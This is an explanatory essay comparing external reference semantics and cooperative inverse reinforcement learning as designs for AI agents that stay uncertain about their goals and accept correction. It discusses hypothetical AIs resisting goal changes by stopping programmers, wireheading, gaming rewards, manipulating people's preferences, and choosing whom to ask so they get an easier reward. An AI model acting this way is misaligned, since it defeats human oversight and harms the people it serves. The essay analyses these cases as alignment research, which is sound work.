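# External reference semantics and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning compared

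## The two proposals and the problem they address

External reference semantics (ERS) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) are two designs for an artificial agent that is uncertain about its goal and learns more about it from what people say or do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described ERS in 2001 in a document on how to build a benevolent machine. Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, defined CIRL in 2016 as a mathematical game between a human and a robot.

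Both designs address a problem with two parts. The first is that people are bad at writing goals down. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. They also cite an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot can maximize its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, which nobody wanted.

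The other half of the problem is that a capable machine that takes its goal as final has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Yudkowsky (2001) illustrates this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* with an imaginary dialogue. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests that this is not what "love" meant and asks it to revise its goals. The AI declines, because a revised AI would be much less likely to fill the universe with copies. It can understand that the programmer meant something else, but its goal gives it no reason to act on that.

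Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this second half only in their opening quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want. Their paper is about how a robot could come to have the right objective in the first place.

### A design document and a conference paper

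Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Version 1.0 came out on 15 June 2001, after a draft for open commentary had circulated in the transhumanist community from April. He calls it a "near-book-length explanation", and he asked academics and futurists for comments. He uses "Friendly", with a capital F, to describe an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, and "Friendliness" for the goal such an AI would have.

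He has in mind a seed AI, one built to understand and rewrite its own source code. He assumes that it could go from its first real self-improvements to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and that it might then control its own nanotechnology, so that nobody could force it to do anything. He makes these assumptions partly as a safety margin, as an engineer might design a toll bridge for far heavier traffic than anyone expects, but he also thought the fast scenario was the most likely one. He also assumes that the programmers will make fundamental philosophical errors.

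Yudkowsky separates three problems: getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly (content), building one that can learn what Friendliness is (acquisition), and building one that wants to learn it (structure). Because he regards programmer error as "nearly certain", he puts little trust in content and devotes most of his effort to structure, which includes external reference semantics (ERS).

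The CIRL paper is a much smaller work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published it in the 2016 proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It is nine pages long and was written for readers who already knew the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The applications they name are self-driving cars, personal assistants and robots that work alongside people. Their model does not require a superintelligent machine or one that can rewrite itself, though they mention the long-term relation between AI and humanity and cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An account of the conference on the Future of Life Institute's website listed the paper among those relevant to long-term AI safety.

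Researchers now often call CIRL and its variants assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent and studies a version in which the human and the assistant must learn over repeated rounds how to act well together.

### Goals, subgoals and evidence

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of goal. A supergoal is something the AI values for itself. A subgoal is something it values only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal, just as a person gets into a car to drive to work. A subgoal's desirability depends on the desirability of what it is expected to lead to and on how likely it is to lead there. In one of his examples, option A has a desirability of 14.81 and event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, so E's desirability is 83 per cent of A's, or 12.29. If A later drops to 10.06, E drops to 8.35.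 In the AI he proposes, Friendliness is the only top-level supergoal, and everything else the AI does, including improving itself, is desirable only because the AI predicts that it will serve Friendliness.

The distinction between subgoals and supergoals matters because a mind tends to correct mistaken subgoals as it learns more facts. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire, but it will use water once it learns better. However, nothing it learns about sponges will show it that it should have wanted something other than a wet one. ERS is meant to make supergoals correctable too, by having the AI treat its current supergoals as hypotheses about an external standard, which they may describe wrongly or incompletely.

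Hypotheses need a rule for responding to evidence, and in both proposals that rule is Bayes' rule. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a cancer test. One per cent of people have the disease, the test misses 2 per cent of those who have it, and it wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who do not. Before the test, a person's odds of having cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result has a probability of 98 per cent with cancer and 10 per cent without it, a ratio of 9.8. The odds after a positive result are therefore 9.8 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent, although most people guess 90 per cent.

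Yudkowsky gets the same figure by counting cases. Among 10,000 people, 98 have cancer and test positive, and 990 test positive but don't have it. In ERS, the hypothesis would be some claim about what Friendliness is, and a programmer's typed remark would take the place of the test result.

### Rewards and decision processes

The CIRL paper uses rewards where Yudkowsky uses goals. A reward function assigns a number to each step based on the situation and the action taken, and the agent tries to maximize the total.

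The usual setting for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

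The vacuum robot can behave badly even when it solves its MDP correctly. Suppose it earns 1 each time it cleans, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. If it cleans once and stops, it collects 1. If it alternates between cleaning and dumping, it collects 1 on every second step, for a discounted total (1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on) of about 5.3. Alternating is therefore the correct solution to the MDP, and the fault lies entirely in the reward function.

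In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. It receives observations that depend on the state and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, a probability distribution over possible states. It chooses actions based on this belief, so an action can be worth taking purely for what it reveals. In CIRL, the hidden part of the state is a parameter, θ (theta), that determines the human's true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies for the human and robot reduces to solving a POMDP.

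That makes the problem easier than it might have been, but it is still hard. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe computing the best strategies during play as intractable in general, because exact solutions require planning in a POMDP. They identify a special class of games in which the robot can determine what the human wants in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for its repeated version of the game, and their reward approaches 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

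### Why the robot should not want coffee

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), from which CIRL takes most of its name, starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first IRL methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, and Russell later co-wrote the CIRL paper.

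The inference assumes that the person being observed acts optimally, or nearly so, to get what she wants. Without some such link between wants and actions, her behaviour would not be evidence of her wants. But if the assumption is strict optimality, mistakes look like preferences, and someone who burns the toast by accident appears to like burnt toast. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection to both IRL and assistance games, which is that they turn facts about how people behave into a specification of how a machine should behave. If human values are incommensurable, so that no common scale ranks them, the "true utility function" that the machine is trying to estimate does not exist.

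To apply IRL directly to the problem of wrong goals, a robot would watch a person, work out her reward function and then act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this plan and illustrate both with examples about coffee.

The first flaw is that the robot would adopt the person's wants as its own. If it inferred from her morning behaviour that she strongly wants coffee, it would want coffee for itself, when the point was for her to get some. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this as easy to fix. The robot's objective should always be to maximise reward for the human, and what it learns about her reward function should only make it better at that.

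The second flaw, which took more work to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A sensible teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the backup supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot has been left too long on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee itself and make a bad cup. Standard IRL doesn't account for any of this, because the robot only watches an expert.

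"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" therefore makes the robot a participant instead of an observer. In a CIRL game, the human, H, knows the reward function and the robot, R, does not, but both are rewarded by that function. This gives H a reason to teach and R a reason to learn, without anyone adding teaching or learning as separate aims. The paper ends by returning to Wiener's warning and suggests that designers should not put a specific purpose into the machine, but should build machines that provably converge on the right one.

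### What kind of thing is being compared

CIRL is the more precise of the two proposals, with a definition, theorems and a simulated experiment. *Creating Friendly AI* has diagrams and a lot of arithmetic but no formal model. It defines no set of states or explicit decision rule, and offers nothing from which to prove a theorem. Yudkowsky admits that the probabilities in one worked example were "pulled out of a hat", though he chose their proportions on purpose, and he cautions that a diagram of goals resembles the AI's thoughts about as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. There was also no program to inspect, because the institute had not begun coding its own AI. Readers of the 2001 text often have to work out from prose and examples the kind of point that CIRL settles by definition.

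ERS is also only one layer of a larger design. Yudkowsky placed two more layers above it: shaper/anchor semantics, by which the AI learns the causes behind its programmers' moral judgements, and causal validity semantics, by which it treats its own code as a possibly faulty product of what its makers intended. Alex_Altair's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI*, named after the document, describes causal validity semantics as subsuming both ERS and shaper/anchor semantics.

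Yudkowsky thought ERS simple enough to add to any existing AI that represents its goals explicitly. He considered it necessary once an AI can resist changes to its supergoals, or even form the idea of protecting them. He did not consider it sufficient, because he thought an AI with ERS alone would stay Friendly through runaway self-improvement only by accident. A weakness in ERS may therefore be one he had already seen and assigned to a higher layer.

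Comparing the two designs raises several questions. One is what each machine is uncertain about, and whether anything would count as its being right. Another is how a typed sentence, or a cup of coffee made in front of the machine, becomes evidence. It may matter whether the human is a source of data or a participant who makes her own choices, and it certainly matters what happens when she is mistaken or lying. The designs also need to be compared on why either machine would accept correction, whether it would still do so after learning nearly everything its humans could teach, and what happens if it can rewrite the code that makes it accept correction. The last question is whether any resemblance between the two texts, which are fifteen years apart, could come from influence or from two groups of people meeting the same problem.

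## What the machine is uncertain about

Yudkowsky uses a simple count to show why an AI that is certain of its goals will protect them. Suppose it has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and a programmer is about to delete G3. If the AI stops him, its future self will work towards all three goals; otherwise, it will work towards only G1 and G2. The AI judges both futures by its current goals and expects to fulfil three of them instead of two if it stops the programmer, so it stops him.

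Subgoals do not cause this trouble. An AI that currently believes in a subgoal can still endorse the rule "drop this subgoal if evidence against it turns up" in advance, because it expects such evidence only if the subgoal really is useless. But a subgoal can be mistaken because there is a fact about whether it leads to the supergoal, and a supergoal can be mistaken only if something outside it determines whether it is correct.

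### Three ways to hold a goal

An AI that can think about its own thoughts might store its goal in a concept named "Friendliness", whose content is a description such as "fulfil requests, don't violate people's volitions, and so on". Yudkowsky distinguishes three things such an AI might take itself to be pursuing: whatever the concept contains, the description itself, or something in the outside world that the description approximates. These would usually lead to the same actions, but not when somebody, including the AI, can change the description.

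Suppose an AI pursues whatever the concept contains, and it considers replacing the content with something easier, such as "do nothing". After the replacement, the AI would fully achieve its goal by doing nothing, so it has no reason under that goal to avoid the change. This is wireheading, in which the AI alters the indicator of success instead of achieving what it indicates.

An AI that pursues the description itself rejects the swap, because it judges the imagined future by the description it holds now and finds that people's requests go unfulfilled. But a programmer's improvement to the description is also a swap, and the AI rejects that too, for the same reason that it protected G3. Yudkowsky calls this AI "too stable".

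An AI with ERS pursues the external referent, Friendliness, and treats its description of Friendliness as its best current account, with a probability attached (92 per cent in one example). Changing the description does not change Friendliness, just as editing the AI's concept of the sky from blue to green would not change the colour of the sky. The AI therefore gains nothing by substituting a description that is easier to satisfy, but it can gain from a programmer's correction, because the correction is information about Friendliness and a better description will help the AI achieve it.

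Yudkowsky argues that the AI can think about Friendliness itself and not only its own description of it, even though anything it looks up in its memory is just another piece of memory. The same is true of how it thinks about the sky. A concept already refers to something when the AI uses it in the ordinary way, and the AI needs a special procedure only to think about the concept as a concept. In practice, it has to distinguish Friendliness from the sensory data about Friendliness and from the current probable description.

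The comparison with the sky has a limit, though. An AI that wrongly believes a stove is cool will predict a cool reading and get a hot one, which reveals the error. In the simplest version of ERS, the AI tests its beliefs about Friendliness by predicting what the programmers will say, so it depends on their answers to reveal its errors.

Two of these ways of holding a goal have close counterparts in a later formal paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In it, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can replace their own utility function, which scores possible histories. A hedonistic agent, in their terms, scores each future by the utility function it will have by then. They prove that its best policy is to install a function that gives every history the maximum score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in the text interface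 that lets it do this, after which its score no longer depends on winning.

A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present utility function and foresees how a modification would change its behaviour. It leaves the bug alone, because an agent that is satisfied with any move will play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent makes only modifications that keep its behaviour optimal according to its original function. They also point out that it will resist designers who discover that the original function was wrong. Letting the function change with learning does not solve this, because a realistic agent that expects such a change has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that does not learn.

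In both external reference semantics (ERS) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI's objective stays fixed while its beliefs about that objective change. The objective is to achieve Friendliness in ERS and to maximize the human's reward in CIRL.

### An 81 per cent chance of being Friendly

An AI that is unsure whether its description of Friendliness is correct still has to compare plans. In Yudkowsky's proposal, it does this by multiplying probabilities. If a future has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the future has an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly.

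The 81 per cent figure is a minimum, because the future might turn out Friendly even if the description is wrong. If the chance of that, given a wrong description, is q, the total is 0.81 + 0.1q, or between 81 and 91 per cent. Leaving q out does no harm as long as it is about the same for every option. A rival future with a 60 per cent chance of fitting the description gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it ranks below the 81 per cent future, as it would if the AI were certain of the description.

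Yudkowsky also thought a single probability for the whole description was too crude. The AI might have strong evidence for one part of it and weak evidence for another, and there might be "vast stretches of known unknowns", things it knows it has not yet learned. He wanted the AI to discover Friendliness piece by piece, as it would any other complicated fact.

### The CIRL game, symbol by symbol

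Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a list of components:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the robot's uncertainty with a small game about making office supplies. The human, H, makes two items, and then the robot, R, makes a much larger batch. Both can make paperclips and staples, but only H knows how much she values each.

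| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples H owns, and which round it is |
| Aᴴ | H's possible actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | R's possible actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | H's stock grows by the items made |
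| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters, θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The joint probability distribution over the first state and θ | Every value of θ is equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | Matters little, since each player acts once |

(R stands for both the robot and the reward function, which the paper distinguishes by typeface.)

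The game starts with a first state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. H sees θ and R does not, but both know P₀. At every step, both see the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, but R does not observe it and cannot use it to work out θ, because the definition makes R's choices depend only on past states and actions.

R does not need the full record of states and actions, which can become very long. Corollary 1 in the paper states that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and R's belief about θ. θ is the only thing hidden from R, and the current state contains everything else that matters for the future, so the past matters only for what it reveals about θ. R can therefore act the same way after any two histories that leave it in the same state with the same belief. H can use R's belief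 too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that, in their version of the game, either player can compute it because both know P₀ and see the actions, so H knows what R still has to learn.

In the original reduction to a POMDP, each step of the plan specifies an action for H for every possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible instructions for each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) identifies this exponential growth as the weakness of the original method and avoids it by using the fact that H is fully informed.

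### ERS in the notation of CIRL

The simplest form of ERS translates fairly directly into CIRL. Θ becomes a set of candidate accounts of Friendliness, and θ is the correct one. P₀ contains the AI's initial probabilities. The reward function gives the value of an outcome under a given account. The programmers' remarks are actions in Aᴴ, and the AI's questions to them are actions in Aᴿ. What Yudkowsky calls probabilistic supergoal content is the AI's belief about θ.

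In this notation, the AI that pursues a fixed description is a robot whose Θ has one member, so H's actions cannot teach it anything about θ. The AI that pursues whatever its concept contains has no counterpart, because it would have to be able to choose θ, and no action in a CIRL game changes θ.

In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the AI decides that its real supergoal must be to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system, and it offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible. A CIRL robot could make the same plan if θ were whatever H wants at the end of the game. But θ is static, so rewiring H would leave the robot's reward function unchanged and make H a less reliable source of information about it.

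*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote on a note in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written, but if it is told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself.

One difference remains even in the simplest case. In CIRL, H knows θ by the definition of the game. In ERS, the AI only believes that the programmers know what Friendliness is, probably because they typed that in, and the belief could be false.

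### What a fixed list leaves out

The closed set Θ is a more serious loss than the static θ. Suppose H in the office-supplies game wants rubber bands, which no value of θ can express. If she makes one paperclip and one staple because she doesn't care about either, R will conclude that she likes them about equally and make 50 of each. More evidence of the same kind will not help, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that already have some. R would likewise be unable to learn an account of Friendliness that nobody included in Θ, which is where Yudkowsky expected the "known unknowns" to be.

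A larger Θ makes such omissions less likely but does not make the set open-ended. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method for assistance games with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, whereas a few earlier studies had used around ten or fewer. The parameters still come from a distribution that the designers specify beforehand.

Yudkowsky describes two ways for an AI to reason about a goal it does not fully know, and CIRL uses only the first. The first is to consider each possibility separately. If Friendliness is X, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing X if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. The same holds if Friendliness is Y, so it should ask. A CIRL robot does this much more rigorously, over every θ in Θ. The second way is to reason that asking the programmers is a good way to find out what Friendliness is, whatever it turns out to be. The AI can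 reason like this even about possibilities it has never thought of.

Adding a hypothesis labelled "something else" to Θ would not reproduce this. The robot would need a reward function for "something else", and any that could be written down would be an ordinary hypothesis. Yudkowsky does not say how to compute with the unlisted part either. He argues only that an AI that keeps receiving information is more likely to achieve the part it doesn't yet know about.

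Dylan Hadfield-Menell, CIRL's first author, has since worked on removing the fixed list of possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, says that CIRL needs all possible goals in advance and cannot represent goals that emerge during an interaction. The paper replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. In its example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, later specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, and then adds that it must not contain dairy. A language model proposes candidate sets of goals from the conversation, discards unlikely ones and compares the others in pairs to rank them. This method loses CIRL's guarantees. Ma and colleagues describe exact inference as intractable and do not claim that their method is optimal or that it converges.

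Their proposal lets the AI form descriptions that were not on any list, and it lets the goals change during the conversation. ERS needs the first change but does not need Friendliness itself to change. Changing goals are reasonable for a shopping assistant, since people often make up their minds as they talk. However, the definition also allows the agent's actions to influence which goals come next, and it rewards the agent for the number of goals satisfied. An agent that optimized this perfectly would have a reason to talk the shopper into goals that are easy to satisfy, which is the envelope problem again. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also gives up a static θ, but each round has its own value, so the robot is still finding out what the human wants in that round.

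*The Specification Trap* asks what the hypotheses are allowed to be. Assistance games can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one, because every θ in Θ picks out some reward function. A version of this objection also applies to ERS. Yudkowsky writes without qualification that the external referent exists, so an AI with only this layer can doubt almost anything about Friendliness except its existence. He is less committed about its form, since nothing in ERS requires Friendliness to be a function that assigns numbers to outcomes.

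### Probabilities and adjustable weights

It is easy to build a system that resembles ERS but isn't. A designer might attach a number to each supergoal, pass those numbers on to the subgoals, adjust them occasionally, and let the AI predict the adjustments. Yudkowsky warns that this by itself is equivalent to giving the AI several goals of different strengths, which certain events raise or lower. He writes, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The so-called supergoals will probably become proxies for the events that adjust them. For example, if typing a word of praise strengthens a goal, the AI may end up pursuing the typed word itself.

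Armstrong and colleagues show how this kind of learning can go wrong. A child has to choose between becoming a banker, which earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor, which earns 1. The parent the child asks determines which reward function is correct. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking and is instead choosing its reward function by choosing a parent. It will ask the mother even if doing so reduces its reward by 1 whatever the career, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 it would get after asking the father.

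They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The agent avoided them and went straight to the money. Until it asked, its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor, so it earned 4.9 by that function but −0.1 by the correct one. The agent had a 50 per cent "probability" for each career even though it could predict the parents' answer with certainty.

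Their remedy is to make the reward function "uninfluenceable", meaning that it depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot control. The child's questions have this property if the parents are certain to agree and the child does not know what they will say, because either answer then reveals something that was already true. A CIRL robot that updates its belief correctly also has this property, because θ is drawn at random before the robot acts. ERS has it to the extent that the AI treats Friendliness as a fact it cannot alter.

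But Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly lack the property. This is a problem for ERS, which Yudkowsky designed to let programmers keep making changes. ERS is safe only if the AI treats those changes as evidence about a fixed standard.

### When uncertainty changes what the machine does

There is one situation in which probabilities and weights really are interchangeable, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a theorem about it. Theorem 2 concerns games with a learning phase, in which H and R take turns, and a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. During deployment R receives no more evidence about θ, so its belief stays the same. It can average the possible reward functions once, weighting each by its probability, and then maximize the average. The theorem expresses this as maximizing reward for the mean θ.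 (The two amount to the same thing when the reward is linear in θ, as it is in the office-supplies game.)

Suppose H makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. After R sees her make two staples, its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. R therefore acts as though each paperclip were worth 1/6 and each staple 5/6. Since 90 staples are then worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, R makes the 90 staples.

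A robot certain that θ = 1/6 would do exactly the same. So would a robot with no uncertainty and two permanent goals, staples with strength 5/6 and paperclips with strength 1/6. In the deployment phase, then, Yudkowsky's warning also holds for a correctly designed CIRL robot, and calling its numbers probabilities doesn't change its behavior.

The difference appears before H acts, when the mean θ is 1/2 and R's best option is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. Two robots could both know how H's action would change their numbers, but one treats her action as evidence about θ, while the other treats it as an event that will reset the strengths of its two goals.

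| H makes | R then makes | Expected value if H's action is evidence | Value by R's old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 75 | 45 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 75 | 45 |
| Average | | 66.7 | 46.7 |

H is equally likely to take any of the three actions. Both robots contain the same numbers and respond to each action in the same way, but only the robot that treats her action as evidence has a reason to let her act. It expects 66.7 if it waits for her and 50 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 16.7 to see what she does. The robot with adjustable weights expects 46.7 by its present goals if it lets her reset them and 50 if it prevents her, so it would give up as much as 3.3 to stop her.

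Uncertainty can affect a choice even when no more evidence is coming. If R thinks that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it will make 50 of each. This is not the best choice under either hypothesis, but it avoids the risk of making 90 of something worthless. But a robot that was certain that θ = 1/2 would also make 50 of each. A robot will do things that no robot with a settled goal would do, such as asking a question or waiting for an answer, only if there is something it could still find out.

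Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2001 without a theorem. He expected uncertainty about Friendliness to "cancel out of most choices", as it did with the 81 and 54 per cent futures, but not when an action would prevent the AI from getting more information. If the description has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, an AI that cuts itself off from its programmers also loses its chance to correct any error. This counts against the action even though the AI has no idea what the correction would be.

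## How human words and actions count as evidence

A person who sees a red ball concludes that it is there because she would expect to see it if it were there and not otherwise. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to what a programmer types. To the AI, the typed words are sensory data, and how strongly they count as evidence about Friendliness depends on their likelihood ratio.

### A hundred thousand possible worlds

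Yudkowsky gives an example in which the AI thinks some action, X, is 90 per cent likely to be Friendly. He imagines 100,000 worlds that fit what the AI knows so far, and sorts them by whether X is Friendly and by what the programmer does about it.

| | Programmer types "X is Friendly" | Programmer types "X is unFriendly" | Programmer types nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
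| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a likelihood. If X is Friendly, the programmer calls it Friendly with probability 0.8 (72,000 out of 90,000), calls it unFriendly with probability 0.0001, and says nothing with probability 0.1999. If X is unFriendly, the programmer calls it Friendly with probability 0.01, calls it unFriendly with probability 0.9, and says nothing with probability 0.09.

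After a remark or a silence, the AI rules out every world in which it would have received something else. "X is Friendly" leaves 72,100 worlds, of which X is Friendly in 72,000, or 99.86 per cent. "X is unFriendly" leaves 9,009 worlds, of which X is unFriendly in 9,000, or 99.90 per cent. Silence leaves 18,891 worlds, of which X is Friendly in 17,991, or 95.24 per cent. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answers. For example, the AI starts with odds of 9 to 1 that X is Friendly, and the remark "X is Friendly" multiplies them by 80 (0.8 divided by 0.01) to give 720 to 1.

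One typed sentence can therefore overturn a belief that the AI held with 90 per cent confidence. Yudkowsky explains that this is mostly because the AI would hardly ever expect to hear the sentence if it were false. Both likelihoods count equally in the ratio, but the rate at which a programmer objects to unFriendly actions has much less room to vary than the rate at which she mistakenly objects to Friendly ones. If she objected to only 45 per cent of unFriendly actions instead of 90, an objection would still make the AI 99.8 per cent sure that X was unFriendly. If she objected to one Friendly action in ten instead of one in 10,000, the AI would be only 50 per cent sure.

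The programmer's silence about X is slight evidence that X is Friendly, because she is more likely to remark on something unFriendly. Yudkowsky calls this an unintended consequence of the numbers. If the AI treated repeated silences as independent, five in a row would raise its confidence that X is Friendly to 99.8 per cent. But a programmer who has not looked at X is silent whether or not it is Friendly, so her silence should not change the AI's estimate.

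He uses the same counts, with the labels reversed, for an ordinary factual claim. The AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries, the programmer types that it does, and the probability rises to 99.90 per cent. Bayes' rule applies in the same way to a claim about curiosity and a claim about the AI's own highest goal, as ERS requires. But the AI can later test the claim about curiosity. Once its own experience supports that claim well enough, it no longer needs the programmer's word, which it would still need for a claim about Friendliness.

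### From Friendliness to the keyboard

The likelihoods depend on a causal story that the AI has to believe. In this story, programmers exist and know something about what "Friendliness" refers to. Their beliefs cause them to type certain words, and the content of the words copies the content of the beliefs. Yudkowsky calls this connection between the words and Friendliness a Bayesian sensory binding. For the AI to receive "X is Friendly", a programmer has to notice X, think about it, reach that conclusion and decide to type it. The AI receives nothing if she doesn't notice X, and the wrong words if she misjudges it.

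This account gives the AI a reason not to fake the evidence. If it fed "X is Friendly" into its own keyboard input, it would know that the words came from itself and would have appeared whether or not X was Friendly. The likelihood ratio would therefore be 1, and its confidence would stay at 90 per cent. In the kind of system with adjustable weights that Yudkowsky warned against, the same words would strengthen the goal no matter who produced them.

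The evidence need not be a plain yes or no. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI is 98 per cent confident that fulfilling user requests leads to Friendliness. A user can press a button to show that he is happy, while the programmers type that the AI was unFriendly in granting his request. The AI can then look for what such failures have in common and try out a rule, such as not granting requests from Saddam Hussein. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to treat a programmer's phrasing as evidence, so that a frank "I really, really don't think you should do this!" would be informative in itself. How far the AI should trust the programmers is a separate problem.

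### What an action reveals

In CIRL, R applies Bayes' rule to H's actions. The likelihoods come from H's policy, or from the policy R assumes she has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the change in R's belief depends on this entire policy as well as on the action R observes.

In the office-supplies game, what R learns from H's action depends on H's policy. If H makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3, R's mean estimate of θ after seeing her do so is 1/6. But an expert who wanted the most valuable pair of items would make two staples whenever θ was below 1/2, and R's mean estimate would then be 1/4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this second policy "demonstration by expert". They show that standard IRL is R's best response to it, so using IRL amounts to assuming that H follows this policy.

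An exactly optimal H would never make a mistake, and anything she did that was wrong for a given θ would rule that θ out completely. Researchers therefore often assume that people are noisily rational, using a formula called a Boltzmann distribution:

P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action under θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how good H is at choosing. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. If θ is 0.2, two staples are worth 1.6 to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 0.4. With β = 1, she chooses these options with probabilities of about 54, 30 and 16 per cent. With β = 5, the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent.

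Assuming some noise allows for mistakes and can also help R distinguish between values of θ. A perfect expert would make two staples at both θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, so R could not tell these values apart. A noisy H with β = 1 would make them 61 per cent of the time at 0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.4, because she loses less by choosing differently when she values the items almost equally. Two staples are therefore modest evidence for the lower value.

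Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this effect in a simulation. H steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and R then steered it alone, using what it had inferred about which areas were valuable. They varied how close to optimal R expected H to be, and measured how much reward R lost by not knowing θ. R lost the least when it expected H to be somewhere between random and optimal. It learned nothing if it expected H to act randomly. If it expected H to act perfectly, it often could not distinguish between values of θ that led to the same best path.

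### The 2001 example as a game

Yudkowsky's example becomes a CIRL game if θ has two values, "X is Friendly" and "X is unFriendly", with a prior probability of 90 per cent for the first. H knows which is true and can type yes, type no or stay silent. Typing takes her a little effort. R then either does X or doesn't, and doing X is good for both players if it is Friendly and bad if it isn't.

The best pair of policies is for R to do X unless H objects, and for H to type only when X is unFriendly. All the likelihoods are then 0 or 1, so silence makes R certain that X is Friendly. In the original example, silence made the AI only 95 per cent sure. Under these policies H never says yes. If she did, R could not apply Bayes' rule, because it gave that word a probability of 0 under both hypotheses.

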